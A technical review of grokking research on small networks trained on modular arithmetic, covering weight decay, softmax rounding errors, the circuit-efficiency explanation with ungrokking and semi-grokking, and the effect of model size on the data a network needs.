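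As the modulus rises, memorization cells become rarer and then disappear, while comprehension cells appear and spread. Grokking cells occur mainly at intermediate moduli. The outcomes change in the same order in Nanda and colleagues' experiment as the training fraction rises, although here the fraction is fixed. Confusion cells also spread, so a larger table does not simply make the task easier.

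Tian and colleagues explain the trend with low-loss regions. A low-loss region is the set of weight settings that give a loss below some limit on a given set of examples. A memorizing network lies inside the region for the training pairs but outside the one for the test pairs. Each additional training pair rules out some weight settings, so fewer settings fit the training set without also fitting the test set.

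Changing the modulus also changes the answers, which makes the seven diagrams hard to compare. So Tian and colleagues ran another version in which they kept the modulus at 1997 and increased only the range of x and y, from 97 values to all 1997. Each table then contains all the smaller ones. Memorization again disappeared and comprehension spread, but there were no grokking cells. When they fixed the modulus at 997 instead, grokking cells appeared at ranges of 197, 397 and 597.

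They argue that grokking needs a training set large enough to determine the rule but small enough for the network to memorize. If the task is hard enough, the training set becomes too large to memorize before it is large enough to determine the rule, and grokking never occurs. This is plausible given the size of their network. Its published dimensions imply about 0.9 million weights, fewer than half the number of training pairs in the largest table. A network of that size probably can't store two million separate answers, so if it fails to learn the rule, it ends in confusion.

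Tian and colleagues trained networks for about 62,000 steps on the largest table and 150,000 on the smallest. The shorter runs could explain some of the confusion, but not why memorization disappears, because a shorter run should leave more networks memorizing. Once two neighboring values of weight decay had led to confusion at a given learning rate, Tian and colleagues also labeled all the stronger values as confusion without training those networks. Every cell for a given table started from the same initial weights and random seed, so the borders could shift with another seed.

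### How the same run gets different labels

The choice of criteria can change a diagram even when the training runs are identical. In a hypothetical run, training accuracy passes 90% at step 800 and 95% at step 1,000. Test accuracy is 60% at step 1,000 and then climbs slowly, passing 90% at step 120,000 and 95% at step 140,000, and stays above 95%.

| Criteria | Label if training stops at step 100,000 | Label if training stops at step 150,000 |
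|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' cutoffs | Memorization | Grokking |
| Tian and colleagues' cutoffs | Memorization | Comprehension |

At step 100,000, test accuracy is still below 90%, so both sets of criteria classify the run as memorization. By step 150,000, the network has generalized. Liu and colleagues' rule now classifies the run as grokking because of the gap of 119,200 steps. Tian and colleagues' rule classifies it as comprehension based only on the 60% test accuracy at step 1,000, however long the rest of the increase takes.

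The criteria also differ on networks that generalize and then fail. Liu and colleagues record the first time accuracy passes the cutoff, so a network that later forgets everything would still count as having generalized. Doshi and colleagues, like Tian and colleagues, use final accuracy, so they would not count that network.

The step budget also affects how runs in real experiments are classified. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes transformers trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. Without weight decay, some runs did not generalize until after step 500,000. Liu and colleagues' limit of 100,000 steps would have put these runs in the memorization region, and a limit of a million steps could have moved them into grokking. All the runs with weight decay generalized within 6,000 steps.

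Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive how far a longer budget moves the border. In their theory, weight decay leaves a small error after the network has fitted its training data, and this error slowly strengthens the features that the rule needs. The speed depends on the learning rate η multiplied by the weight decay λ. For weak decay, the lowest learning rate at which the network generalizes within T steps is approximately

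η* = C / (λT),

where C depends on the network and the task. Doubling the number of steps halves the learning rate required, so a strip of memorization cells along the border turns into grokking cells. The derivation tracks only one frequency and simplifies the training dynamics, but the predicted scaling also appeared in a grid of 84 × 90 trained networks and in a smaller grid of transformers.

The power law in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* implies an even larger shift. Its exponent for the learning rate is −0.50, so ten times as many steps would make up for a learning rate 100 times lower. In Pracher and colleagues' theory, they would make up for a learning rate only ten times lower. The two results come from different optimizers and ranges of settings, and a hundredfold change goes well beyond the learning rates in that sweep.

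From that sweep's diagram, its author also conjectured that a weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalization however long training lasts. The runs can't establish this because they stop at step 150,000, and some of those with a decay of 0.1 did generalize. In Pracher and colleagues' theory, the border on the weak-decay side keeps moving as training gets longer. Only the strong-decay side has a fixed limit, beyond which the useful features settle at a level too low for generalization.

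## Experiments on weight decay and other regularization

The phase diagrams show that weight decay can change the outcome of a run on a fixed training set. Power and colleagues compared nine training methods on the S5 multiplication table, running each for up to 100,000 steps, and found that weight decay more than halved the data needed relative to most of the others.

The simplest method was Adam, the optimizer that AdamW extends, with no weight decay and with each update computed on a random batch of examples. The other eight were variations on it:

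- Full batch: each update used the whole training set, with or without random noise added to the update.
- Weight noise: the network ran with small random changes to its weights.
- Dropout: training randomly zeroed 10% of the values that each layer passes on.
- Learning rate: about three times higher or lower.
- Weight decay: a decay of 1 pulled the weights either towards zero or towards their initial values.

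The network fitted its training data well within the training budget with every method, so the methods differed in how well they generalized. Noise improved generalization, but even full-batch training without noise led to some generalization at high training fractions. The learning rate had to stay within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

Decay towards the initial weights worked almost as well as decay towards zero, although it only keeps the weights from moving far and does not push them towards zero. Power and colleagues therefore think the advantage of small weights explains only part of the benefit of weight decay.

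They chose their default settings, including a weight decay of 1, partly for performance on S5, and they tried dropout and weight noise at only one strength each. Better tuning of those two methods might have narrowed the gap.

### Omnigrok and the weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the effect of weight decay through the parameter norm. They train networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, and record the training and test loss. The two losses have differently shaped curves when plotted against the norm.

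The training loss is L-shaped as a function of the weight norm. It is high at small norms, where the network can't fit the data, and close to zero at all larger norms. The test loss is U-shaped, with a minimum near some norm w_c. A network with a norm well above w_c can therefore fit its training data perfectly without generalizing. Because the training loss is flat there, weight decay or something similar has to bring the norm down toward w_c.

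If weight decay is the only force left, the norm shrinks exponentially from its starting value w₀ and reaches w_c after a time

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / λ,

where λ is the weight decay. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 1 halves the norm in about 690 steps, while a decay of 0.01 takes about 69,000. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table at p = 113. The number of steps to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay over roughly two orders of magnitude, although some seeds consistently took longer than others.

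The range of weight norms at which a network generalizes also depends on the amount of data. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this range narrowed as the training set shrank, and below a minimum size no norm gave a low test error. With the same method, the minimum for the transformer was about 25% of the addition table. These minimums still depend on the step budget, since each network trained at its fixed norm for a limited time. Truong and colleagues later found that a high fixed norm delays generalization without preventing it.

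Liu, Michaud and Tegmark analyze the toy addition network used in the original phase diagrams. They describe its state by the norm of the decoder and by how disordered the embeddings are, from evenly spaced to random. After the network memorizes the training data, weight decay lowers the norm until the training loss starts to rise. The network then moves along the border of the low-loss region towards more orderly embeddings. This border leads to the generalizing solution with 45 or 55 training pairs but not with 25 or 35, so they conclude that with the smaller sets the network would not generalize however long it trained.

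When the border does lead there, the time is approximately

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ),

where L is the whole distance in log norm from the memorizing network to the generalizing solution, h the initial disorder of the embeddings, η the learning rate and θ the angle of the border, which is smaller with more data. In this approximation, weight decay determines only how fast the network travels, and the training set determines whether the route exists. The analysis allows the embeddings to vary only along one line between random and evenly spaced, so a real network might find another route.

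### Too little and too much decay

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* varied the weight decay for networks trained on 20% of the addition table at p = 97, with three seeds per setting and up to 400,000 steps. The table shows the results for a network with four hidden layers and no attention, trained by gradient descent with momentum. The delay is the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. The last column extrapolates from the delay measured at a weight decay of 0.001, assuming that delay is inversely proportional to weight decay.

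| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay | Delay if proportional to 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | 2,530,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 507,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 253,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 | 51,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The simple rule fits well, and it predicts that training with a weight decay of 0.00001 would need about six times the available steps to generalize. The failures at that setting therefore do not show that weak decay prevents generalization.

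A transformer trained with AdamW in the same study gave a similar result at weak decay. All three runs grokked with a weight decay of 0.1, after a mean delay of about 203,000 steps, but none did with 0.01. If the delay were inversely proportional to weight decay, it would be about two million steps at 0.01. Even with the exponent of −0.64 from Kataria's sweep, it would be about 900,000.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates the critical weight decay for modular addition at 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200), based on 210 runs compared at matched training lengths. Above this value, the time to grok follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.76. If that trend continues below it, longer training runs would give a lower estimate.

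Strong weight decay prevents grokking for a different reason. With a decay of 0.002 or more, the network in the table did not reach 99% accuracy even on its training pairs within 60,000 steps. This limit depends on the network and its settings, since a network with two hidden layers and a lower learning rate grokked with a decay of 0.002 in the same study. Strong decay can also make a network lose its fit to the training data. In one run from Pracher and colleagues' grid, on addition modulo 23, training accuracy rose to 95% and then fell to 20%.

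Ootani found both kinds of failure in a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 10. The share of successful runs was 20% without decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and 0% with 1. Ootani calls this an inverted U, though the rise is less certain than the fall. Ootani lists ten seeds per setting, but ten runs can't give 27%, a figure that matches a separate experiment at the same decay, in which 81 of 300 runs succeeded. The difference between 20% and 27% is well within the noise.

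With a weight decay of 1, the mean of the best test accuracies was 2%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. A network that always gives the most common answer in its training set could score this low. That answer is the rarest in the test set, because each answer appears ten times in the full table. The low score suggests that the decay prevented the network from fitting the task at all.

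### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues' million-step division run used Adam without it, and Gromov's network grokked under plain gradient descent. The weight norm doesn't have to fall either, so *Omnigrok*'s account can't cover every case. *When Data Falls Short*, a 2025 paper on networks trained to imitate other networks, reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction while the norm rose throughout training.

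Whether a network needs regularization to grok depends partly on the loss function. Gromov's network used mean squared error, which measures the distance between the network's scores and fixed targets, so scores that are too large increase the loss. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why shallow networks can grok with mean squared error and no regularization. Networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in their version of this experiment.

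Most transformers in grokking research use cross-entropy instead. It first turns the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function,

probability of answer c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Once the network gets every training answer right, multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers this loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that updates after memorization point largely in this direction. The scores grow, the loss and its gradients shrink, and learning slows down. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, cite an estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Adam is far faster because it rescales small gradients.

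### Rounding errors in the softmax

Growing scores eventually cause rounding errors in the loss. For a correctly answered example, the loss is log(1 + e^−m), where the margin m measures how far the correct score exceeds the others combined. In theory the loss is always positive, but in the usual 32-bit format, 1 + e^−m rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the correct score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

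Networks with two hidden layers were trained on addition modulo 113 without regularization. With 40% of the addition table as training data, softmax collapse came before any improvement in test accuracy. With more data, the networks started to generalize but stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision postponed the collapse and allowed further progress. Smaller training sets are easier to fit, so collapse happens sooner.

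Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function, called StableMax, that grows only linearly for positive scores. The network now grokked when trained on 40% of the table without weight decay, even though its norm rose substantially. StableMax also changes the loss that training minimizes, so this result alone can't show that rounding had prevented grokking. In a more direct test that supports their explanation, they removed the correct answers' gradients from a network that was already generalizing, and its progress stopped.

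*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by rewriting the calculation to avoid the rounding error while leaving the loss mathematically the same. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, networks using the standard and corrected versions both reached 61% test accuracy. The standard version then fell to 23% after a spike in the training loss, while the corrected one rose to 85%.

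Weight decay does not always keep the margin below the rounding limit. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, Barron and colleagues' correction sped up grokking on all five seeds and raised mean test accuracy from 94% to 100%. They calculate that, with Adam's default settings, weight decay does not stop the margin from growing until it reaches about 18.4, just past the limit.

Rounding errors can also help a network generalize. After collapse, the wrong answers still have small gradients, which slowly distort the weights. When a correct answer's gradient reappears, Adam has adapted to tiny gradients and takes far too large a step, so the loss spikes. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' experiments on modular division, each spike came with a jump in test accuracy. Computing the loss in 64-bit precision removed the spikes. Barron and colleagues argue that whether spikes help or hurt depends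 on how the network controls its weight norm.

A threshold measured without regularization may therefore depend on the computer's number format. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment, models trained on 40% of the table generalized with StableMax but not with the ordinary softmax, so the examples were sufficient. Training the softmax model for longer may not help, because its useful gradients have disappeared. Other numerical failures can occur even when collapse is prevented. Prieto and colleagues found that with plain gradient descent on 30% of the table, many updates became too small to change the stored weights.

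Weight decay could have helped in the S5 comparison partly by avoiding these errors, since the methods without it used Adam and had nothing else to limit the growth of the scores.

### Less data or less time?

Weight decay clearly reduces the amount of training data a network needs to generalize within a fixed number of steps, unless it is strong enough to interfere with fitting. An effect on speed alone could produce the same curves, so they don't show that weight decay lets a network generalize from data that would otherwise never be enough.

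Suppose that a network with a decay of 1 needs 10,000 steps to generalize from 30% of the table. Suppose also that the time rises by 45% for every percentage point of data removed, and that it is inversely proportional to the decay. With a budget of 100,000 steps, the measured thresholds would be:

| Weight decay | Smallest training fraction that generalizes in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
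| 0.01 | 36% |

The threshold moves by 12 points, but in this example every network would generalize from any of these fractions if training continued. Raising the decay tenfold has the same effect as allowing ten times as many steps.

The million-step division run, which had no weight decay, is an example of this problem. Judged by its accuracy after 100,000 steps, that network would have appeared to need more than half the table. The S5 comparison stops at 100,000 steps, so it can't show whether weight decay lowers the critical size or only speeds up generalization. Varma and colleagues' finding that the threshold at convergence does not depend on the strength of weight decay favors the second explanation. Testing this on S5 would require training the networks without weight decay for much longer, with a loss calculation precise enough that rounding doesn't stop them from learning first.

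## Retraining tests of the circuit-efficiency explanation

Weight decay might let networks grok from a smaller training set, or it might only make grokking happen sooner. Which is true depends on why small training sets fail. Varma and colleagues argue that they fail because memorizing a few examples takes less parameter norm than computing the rule. If so, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it when its training set shrinks far enough, whatever the strength of weight decay. They tested this by retraining networks that had grokked.

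### Why the two costs cross

Weight decay favors the circuit that produces a given score with less weight norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit. When the training set gains an example, a network that computes the rule already answers it correctly, so its weights don't need to change. A memorizing network almost always gets the new example wrong and needs extra norm to store the answer.

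With fewer than about five examples, memorizing should be more efficient than generalizing. The two become equally efficient at some larger training-set size, unless memorizing is still more efficient on the full table.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that, for equally high scores, memorizing takes a squared norm of 1 per example and the rule takes a squared norm of 1,000 in total. The weight decay penalty, (α/2)‖θ‖², is then:

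| Training examples | Memorizing, α = 1 | Rule, α = 1 | Memorizing, α = 0.1 | Rule, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 500 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 50 |

Memorizing incurs a smaller penalty than the rule below 1,000 examples and a larger one above. Cutting α to a tenth cuts both penalties to a tenth, so the crossing stays at 1,000. This is why Varma and colleagues predict that the threshold at convergence does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. The illustration holds the scores fixed, but in a real network weaker decay lets them grow. The crossing then stays the same only if the norms of both circuits grow in the same proportion, which the mathematical model of Varma and colleagues assumes.

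Efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using, but grokking also requires that circuit to develop slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where two fixed lookup tables, one for the rule and one for memorization, stood in for the circuits. Gradient descent adjusted only how much each table contributed to the output. When the rule's table had half the norm of the memorizing table but a slower start, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the rule's table had twice the norm of the memorizing table, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

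In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma said that memorizing and generalizing rely heavily on the same weights in a trained network, and he called the model's fully independent circuits "completely unrealistic." Researchers therefore cannot measure the norm of each circuit inside one network. To compare the norms, his group had to train separate networks that only memorized or only computed the rule.

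### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the addition table modulo p = 113. To get networks that could only memorize, they replaced the answers with random ones. To get networks that computed only the rule, they trained on large parts of the table and kept the networks for which more than 95% of the output came from the waves of the Fourier solution. They varied the seed, weight decay and training-set size, then compared the norms of networks with similar scores for the correct answers.

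As predicted, the memorizing networks needed more norm as the training set grew, while the rule networks needed the same norm at every size. But the norms varied a lot between seeds, especially for memorizing, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less norm than the rule networks. Varma and colleagues suspect that each algorithm has many possible circuits, for example rules built on different sets of frequencies, and that the initial weights determine which one training finds. If so, the training-set size at which the rule becomes more efficient than memorizing would differ between runs.

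The random answers probably make memorizing look less efficient than it is on a real addition table, where 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer and a network can store one answer for both. For this reason, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gave swapped pairs the same random answer when measuring how much a network can memorize. More efficient memorizing would move the crossing to a larger training set, but its efficiency would still fall as the number of examples grew.

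Truong and colleagues' measurements also fit the idea that the norm needed to implement the rule doesn't depend on training-set size. The norm at which their networks grokked hardly changed with the training fraction. It did fall with stronger weight decay, from about 63 at a decay of 0.3 to 55 at 1 and 49 at 3. The training-set size at which the memorizing and generalizing norms cross could still stay the same if stronger decay lowers both in the same proportion. This support is indirect because the norm at the moment of grokking may still include remnants of the memorizing circuit.

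### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they learned the rule, then kept training them on a subset. One series of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero on the smallest subsets, stayed high on larger ones, and settled at intermediate values for sizes in between. The change from high to near-zero accuracy was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

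Varma and colleagues repeated the test on nine other tasks, including modular operations and composition of permutations, with 100,000 steps of retraining. Many of these networks also lost test accuracy, often almost all of it. On most of the tasks, the transition happened at the same training-set size for every strength of weight decay. The exceptions may be runs that had not finished. In the AXRP interview, Varma said he was fairly sure that ungrokking takes longer with weaker weight decay, although the paper doesn't include that result.

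The network had already seen every example in the subset, so its loss of the rule differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material. The result is also hard to explain with some other theories of grokking. Liu and colleagues, for example, attribute delayed generalization to the time it takes to arrange the embeddings. A grokked network already has well-arranged embeddings, so their theory doesn't explain why it would lose the rule. Varma argues in the AXRP interview that something else must change when the training set shrinks, and he thinks it is the relative efficiency of the circuits.

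Another possibility is that a small training set makes the rule unstable. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Yuandong Tian, 2025) analyzes two-layer networks in which each hidden unit learns by increasing a score for how well its output tracks the training answers. The waves of the Fourier solution are local maxima of this score when there is enough data, but with too little, the maxima are features that do not generalize.

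Tian presents this as a theoretical foundation for the efficiency hypothesis, but the mechanism is somewhat different. In Varma and colleagues' model, both solutions are available at every training-set size and training favors the more efficient one, whereas in Tian's, a small training set removes the peaks that held the rule in place. A grokked network would presumably drift away from the rule in either case, so ungrokking alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

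### Semi-grokking

At the crossing, neither circuit has an advantage. The network might then use only one of them or a mixture of both, depending on how quickly scores grow with the weights. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. In the model of Varma and colleagues, a circuit that supplies a share s of the total score then needs a squared norm of

s^(2/κ) P²,

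where P is the norm it would need to supply the whole score. For two equally efficient circuits with P = 1, using only one costs 1. If κ = 1, an even split costs 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, so a mixture is better. If κ = 4, an even split costs 2 × (1/2)^0.5 ≈ 1.41, so a single circuit is better. The change comes at κ = 2.

A mixture of the memorizing and generalizing circuits could lead to semi-grokking, where test accuracy rises late but only to a middling level. This requires the balance between the two circuits to vary across inputs. If the balance were the same for every input, the stronger circuit would decide every test answer, and accuracy would jump from 0% to 100%. In the AXRP interview, Varma attributes the intermediate values to the generalizing circuit being more confident on some inputs than on others.

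Semi-grokking is hard to produce because training near the crossing is very slow and the crossing varies by seed. Varma and colleagues therefore chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical crossing, hoping that some seeds would produce two similarly efficient circuits. They trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking when training ended, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

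Varma and colleagues looked more closely at one hand-picked run on 1,532 examples, or 12% of the table. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and test accuracy rose to 100%. They suggest that the network had found a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit. The drop in norm fits this explanation well. After 32 million epochs, the test loss rose again, which they could not explain.

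This run shows that a long plateau at middling accuracy may not be final, and the same may be true of the six clear cases. The retraining runs are better evidence for stable mixtures, because the generalizing circuit's score for the correct answer, relative to the memorizing circuit's, rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as the subset grew. However, the method for separating the two scores is rough and tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit's score.

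Huang and colleagues also report semi-grokking at p = 113. For a transformer with a hidden size of 64, half that of Varma and colleagues' network, they place it between 2,000 and 3,000 examples. This range comes from accuracies averaged over 11 seeds, and an average of 55% could reflect six networks that generalized and five that did not. However, they show one run of a smaller network that settled at middling accuracy. They use the word "ungrokking" for networks that start from random weights and never generalize. Since those networks never learned the rule, their failure doesn't replicate the retraining result.

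### A different threshold for each starting point

New networks needed more examples than grokked ones to reach the same accuracy, which would not happen if a single crossing determined the outcome. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, a network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while grokked networks settled at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Nanda and colleagues' similar networks, trained for up to 40,000 epochs, needed even more examples.

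| Starting weights | Length of training | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked on the full table | To convergence | 800–1,000 | About 70% test accuracy |
| Random | Millions of epochs | About 2,000 | About 70% test accuracy |
| Random | 40,000 epochs | 2,554 | No generalization |
| Random | 40,000 epochs | 3,831 | Generalization |

Unfinished training may explain part of the difference between new and grokked networks, and another part seems to come from new networks settling on worse solutions. Varma and colleagues compared the final training losses in their retraining experiment and found that networks starting from the rule always ended with a lower loss than networks starting from random weights. So on the subsets where the grokked networks kept the rule, the rule was the better solution, and the new networks had failed to reach it. This suggests that the crossing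 is closer to the lower figure.

Retraining could also underestimate the threshold. A grokked network might keep using the rule below the crossing because every small change to its weights increases the loss, much as hysteresis in a first-order transition keeps a material in its old phase. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. A threshold at convergence is therefore meaningful only if the starting weights are specified.

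The theory also gives no way to calculate the threshold in advance. In the AXRP interview, Varma confirmed that the theory predicts a transition that does not depend on weight decay, but does not predict the number of examples at which it occurs.

### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection is that some networks grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' million-step division run and Gromov's experiments. If nothing penalizes the weight norm, it is unclear why a network would switch to the circuit that needs a smaller one.

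Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, but they do not accept that it is wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does, and that the speed of the switch depends on the combined strength of the two. Weakening the weight decay would then slow grokking but not eliminate it.

Some theory supports this. In networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, gradient descent gradually moves toward solutions with a large margin for their norm, even without weight decay. The margin is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others, so this is close to a preference for efficiency. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) shows that two-layer networks can grok this way, but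 extremely slowly. Test accuracy rose sharply after about 10⁷ steps with weight decay, but without it the rise stretched over training times from 10^100 to 10^10,000, which are impossible to reach with a constant learning rate. The million-step division run was far faster, so this effect alone can't explain it.

In *When Data Falls Short*, networks grokked without weight decay when they learned from the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked a related task. The paper presents this as a refutation of explanations based on weight decay. Without a teacher, however, networks trained on 30% of the table grokked within 15,000 iterations only when weight decay was used. Imitating a teacher changes what a network has to fit, so the result is weak evidence about the competition between memorizing and generalizing when a network learns from correct answers alone.

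Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly prevents the rounding errors and runaway scores described earlier. This does not explain why a grokked network loses the rule when trained further with weight decay on a small subset, but keeps it when the subset is larger. Weight decay could well both prevent those numerical problems and favor the more efficient circuit.

Retraining without weight decay would test more directly whether gradient descent also prefers efficient circuits. If it does, a network that grokked without weight decay should ungrok when retrained on a dataset below some critical size. Varma agreed in the AXRP interview that the theory predicts this, but cautioned that dataset size may not be the right quantity to vary for every kind of efficiency.

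The experiment would need a control group that continues training on the original data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks without weight decay can stop generalizing after about 10⁷ steps even when the training set stays the same. Without a control group, an experimenter could mistake this collapse for ungrokking.

### Why stronger decay still reduces the data needed

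Power and colleagues found that weight decay reduces the data needed on S5, but they measured the threshold within a step budget. Stronger decay can lower that threshold just by speeding up learning. The retraining results concern the threshold at convergence, so the two findings need not conflict.

A made-up formula shows how both results can hold for the same network. Suppose that the number of steps needed to generalize from D examples with weight decay λ is

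T = 100,000,000 / (λ (D − 1,000)).

The time becomes infinite at 1,000 examples for every λ, and the measured thresholds are:

| Weight decay | Within 100,000 steps | Within 10 million steps | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Cutting the decay from 1 to 0.1 raises the threshold more than fivefold with the short budget, but by only 9% with the long budget.

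The power law fitted in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also implies that more weight decay can compensate for less data. Time scales as λ^−0.64 and as D^−2.04, so for a fixed number of steps the required training fraction is proportional to λ^(−0.64/2.04), or about λ^−0.31. Increasing weight decay tenfold would roughly halve the required fraction, for example from 80% of the table to 39%.

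Other experiments also mostly show that weaker weight decay slows grokking. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learning two or three tasks at once took about 28,000 to 45,000 steps with a decay of 0.2 to 0.3. With a decay of 0.1, they took about 98,000 steps for two tasks and 152,000 for three, and without decay they did not grok. Nanda and colleagues also state that weaker decay slows grokking, but the averages they list rise with stronger decay, from about 3,000 epochs at 0.3 to 20,000 at 3, so either the statement or the list must be wrong.

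Like Pracher and colleagues, Tian traces the effect on speed to the small error that weight decay leaves after memorization. When decay is weak, the training signal reaching the hidden layer is proportional to the strength of the decay. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 71 grokked with a decay of 0.0002 but not with zero decay. The amount of data determines whether the hidden layer learns features that generalize.

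Later papers often use Varma and colleagues' term "critical size" for thresholds measured within a limited number of training steps. Ootani describes Varma and colleagues' critical size as the mechanistic counterpart of such a threshold. *When Data Falls Short* trained networks for 30,000 iterations on 20% of the table, about 2,290 examples at its modulus of 107. It puts the critical size at 25% of the table and calls generalization below that impossible. In Varma and colleagues' long run at p = 113, the network generalized from only 1,532 examples, but it took about 18 million epochs.

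In their retraining experiments, Varma and colleagues showed that the threshold is independent of weight decay for networks that had already grokked, but the S5 networks started from random weights. A new network can settle on a worse solution than a grokked one, and the strength of the decay might affect how often this happens, so stronger decay could still lower the threshold for new networks even after unlimited training. Testing this would require repeating the sweep from 1,500 to 2,050 examples at several decay strengths, with runs of tens of millions of epochs.

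## Experiments on model size

Published results conflict on whether larger networks need more or less data to generalize. Huang and colleagues found that larger transformers learned modular addition from fewer examples, but Zhu, Fu and colleagues concluded in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) that larger models need more.

The two groups compared model sizes on different tasks. Zhu and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, but only at one size. They compared sizes on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative. In the table, hidden size is the number of values the network uses to represent each word or symbol.

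| | Huang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Sentiment of IMDB reviews |
| Network | One-layer transformer that reads left to right | Transformer that reads in both directions |
| Sizes | Hidden size 32 to 64 | Hidden size 16 to 256; separately, 2 to 6 layers |
| Training data | 2,000 to 4,000 pairs | 10% to 100% of about 21,000 reviews |
| Initial weights | Main text gives no scale | Ten times the usual size |
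| Weight decay | AdamW, but main text gives no strength | AdamW, 0.01 |
| Training length | Main text gives no limit | No limit given for the size comparison |
| Criterion | Near-perfect test accuracy, averaged over 11 seeds | Test accuracy of 80% |
| Larger networks need | Less data | More data |

### What could reverse the result

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, networks with a hidden size of 64 reached near-perfect test accuracy with 3,000 training pairs, or 23% of the table. Those with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000, or 31%. All the networks memorized their training pairs within a few epochs, so a lack of capacity to memorize does not explain why the smaller ones needed more data.

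The larger networks may simply have learned faster. Under Kataria's power law, doubling the width cuts the time to generalize by about 17%, which would lower the required training fraction by about 9% for a fixed number of steps. The drop here was 25%, but the law comes from networks without attention, so the difference doesn't show that size also changes the threshold at convergence.

Width could also make the rule itself easier to compute. In Gromov's hand-built solution, adding hidden units makes the unwanted waves cancel more completely, so accuracy rises with width. Accuracy also rose with width in the trained networks. They reached 100% at smaller widths than the hand-built solution because training can fine-tune the waves' phases.

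On IMDB, the large initial weights may partly explain the opposite result. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, AdamW shrinks the weights by only 0.001% per step, so undoing a tenfold enlargement takes about 230,000 steps. In a one-layer network with these settings, test accuracy stayed near 50% until about step 350,000 and then jumped to about 87%. If larger networks take longer to shrink to a norm at which they generalize, a fixed training length would make them appear to need more data.

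The 80% cutoff could also exaggerate small differences in accuracy, because the transition is smoother on reviews than on modular addition. On addition, Zhu and colleagues' network stayed below 50% test accuracy with 1,500 pairs and reached about 100% with 2,000. On IMDB, accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to 80% as the dataset grew. On Yelp, which has about 352,000 training reviews, cutting the data to a tenth lowered accuracy by about 5%, or roughly one point for every 18 percentage points of data. A network that scored one point lower could therefore appear to need far more data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the transition is smoother because the datasets are larger and language needs more complicated representations than modular arithmetic.

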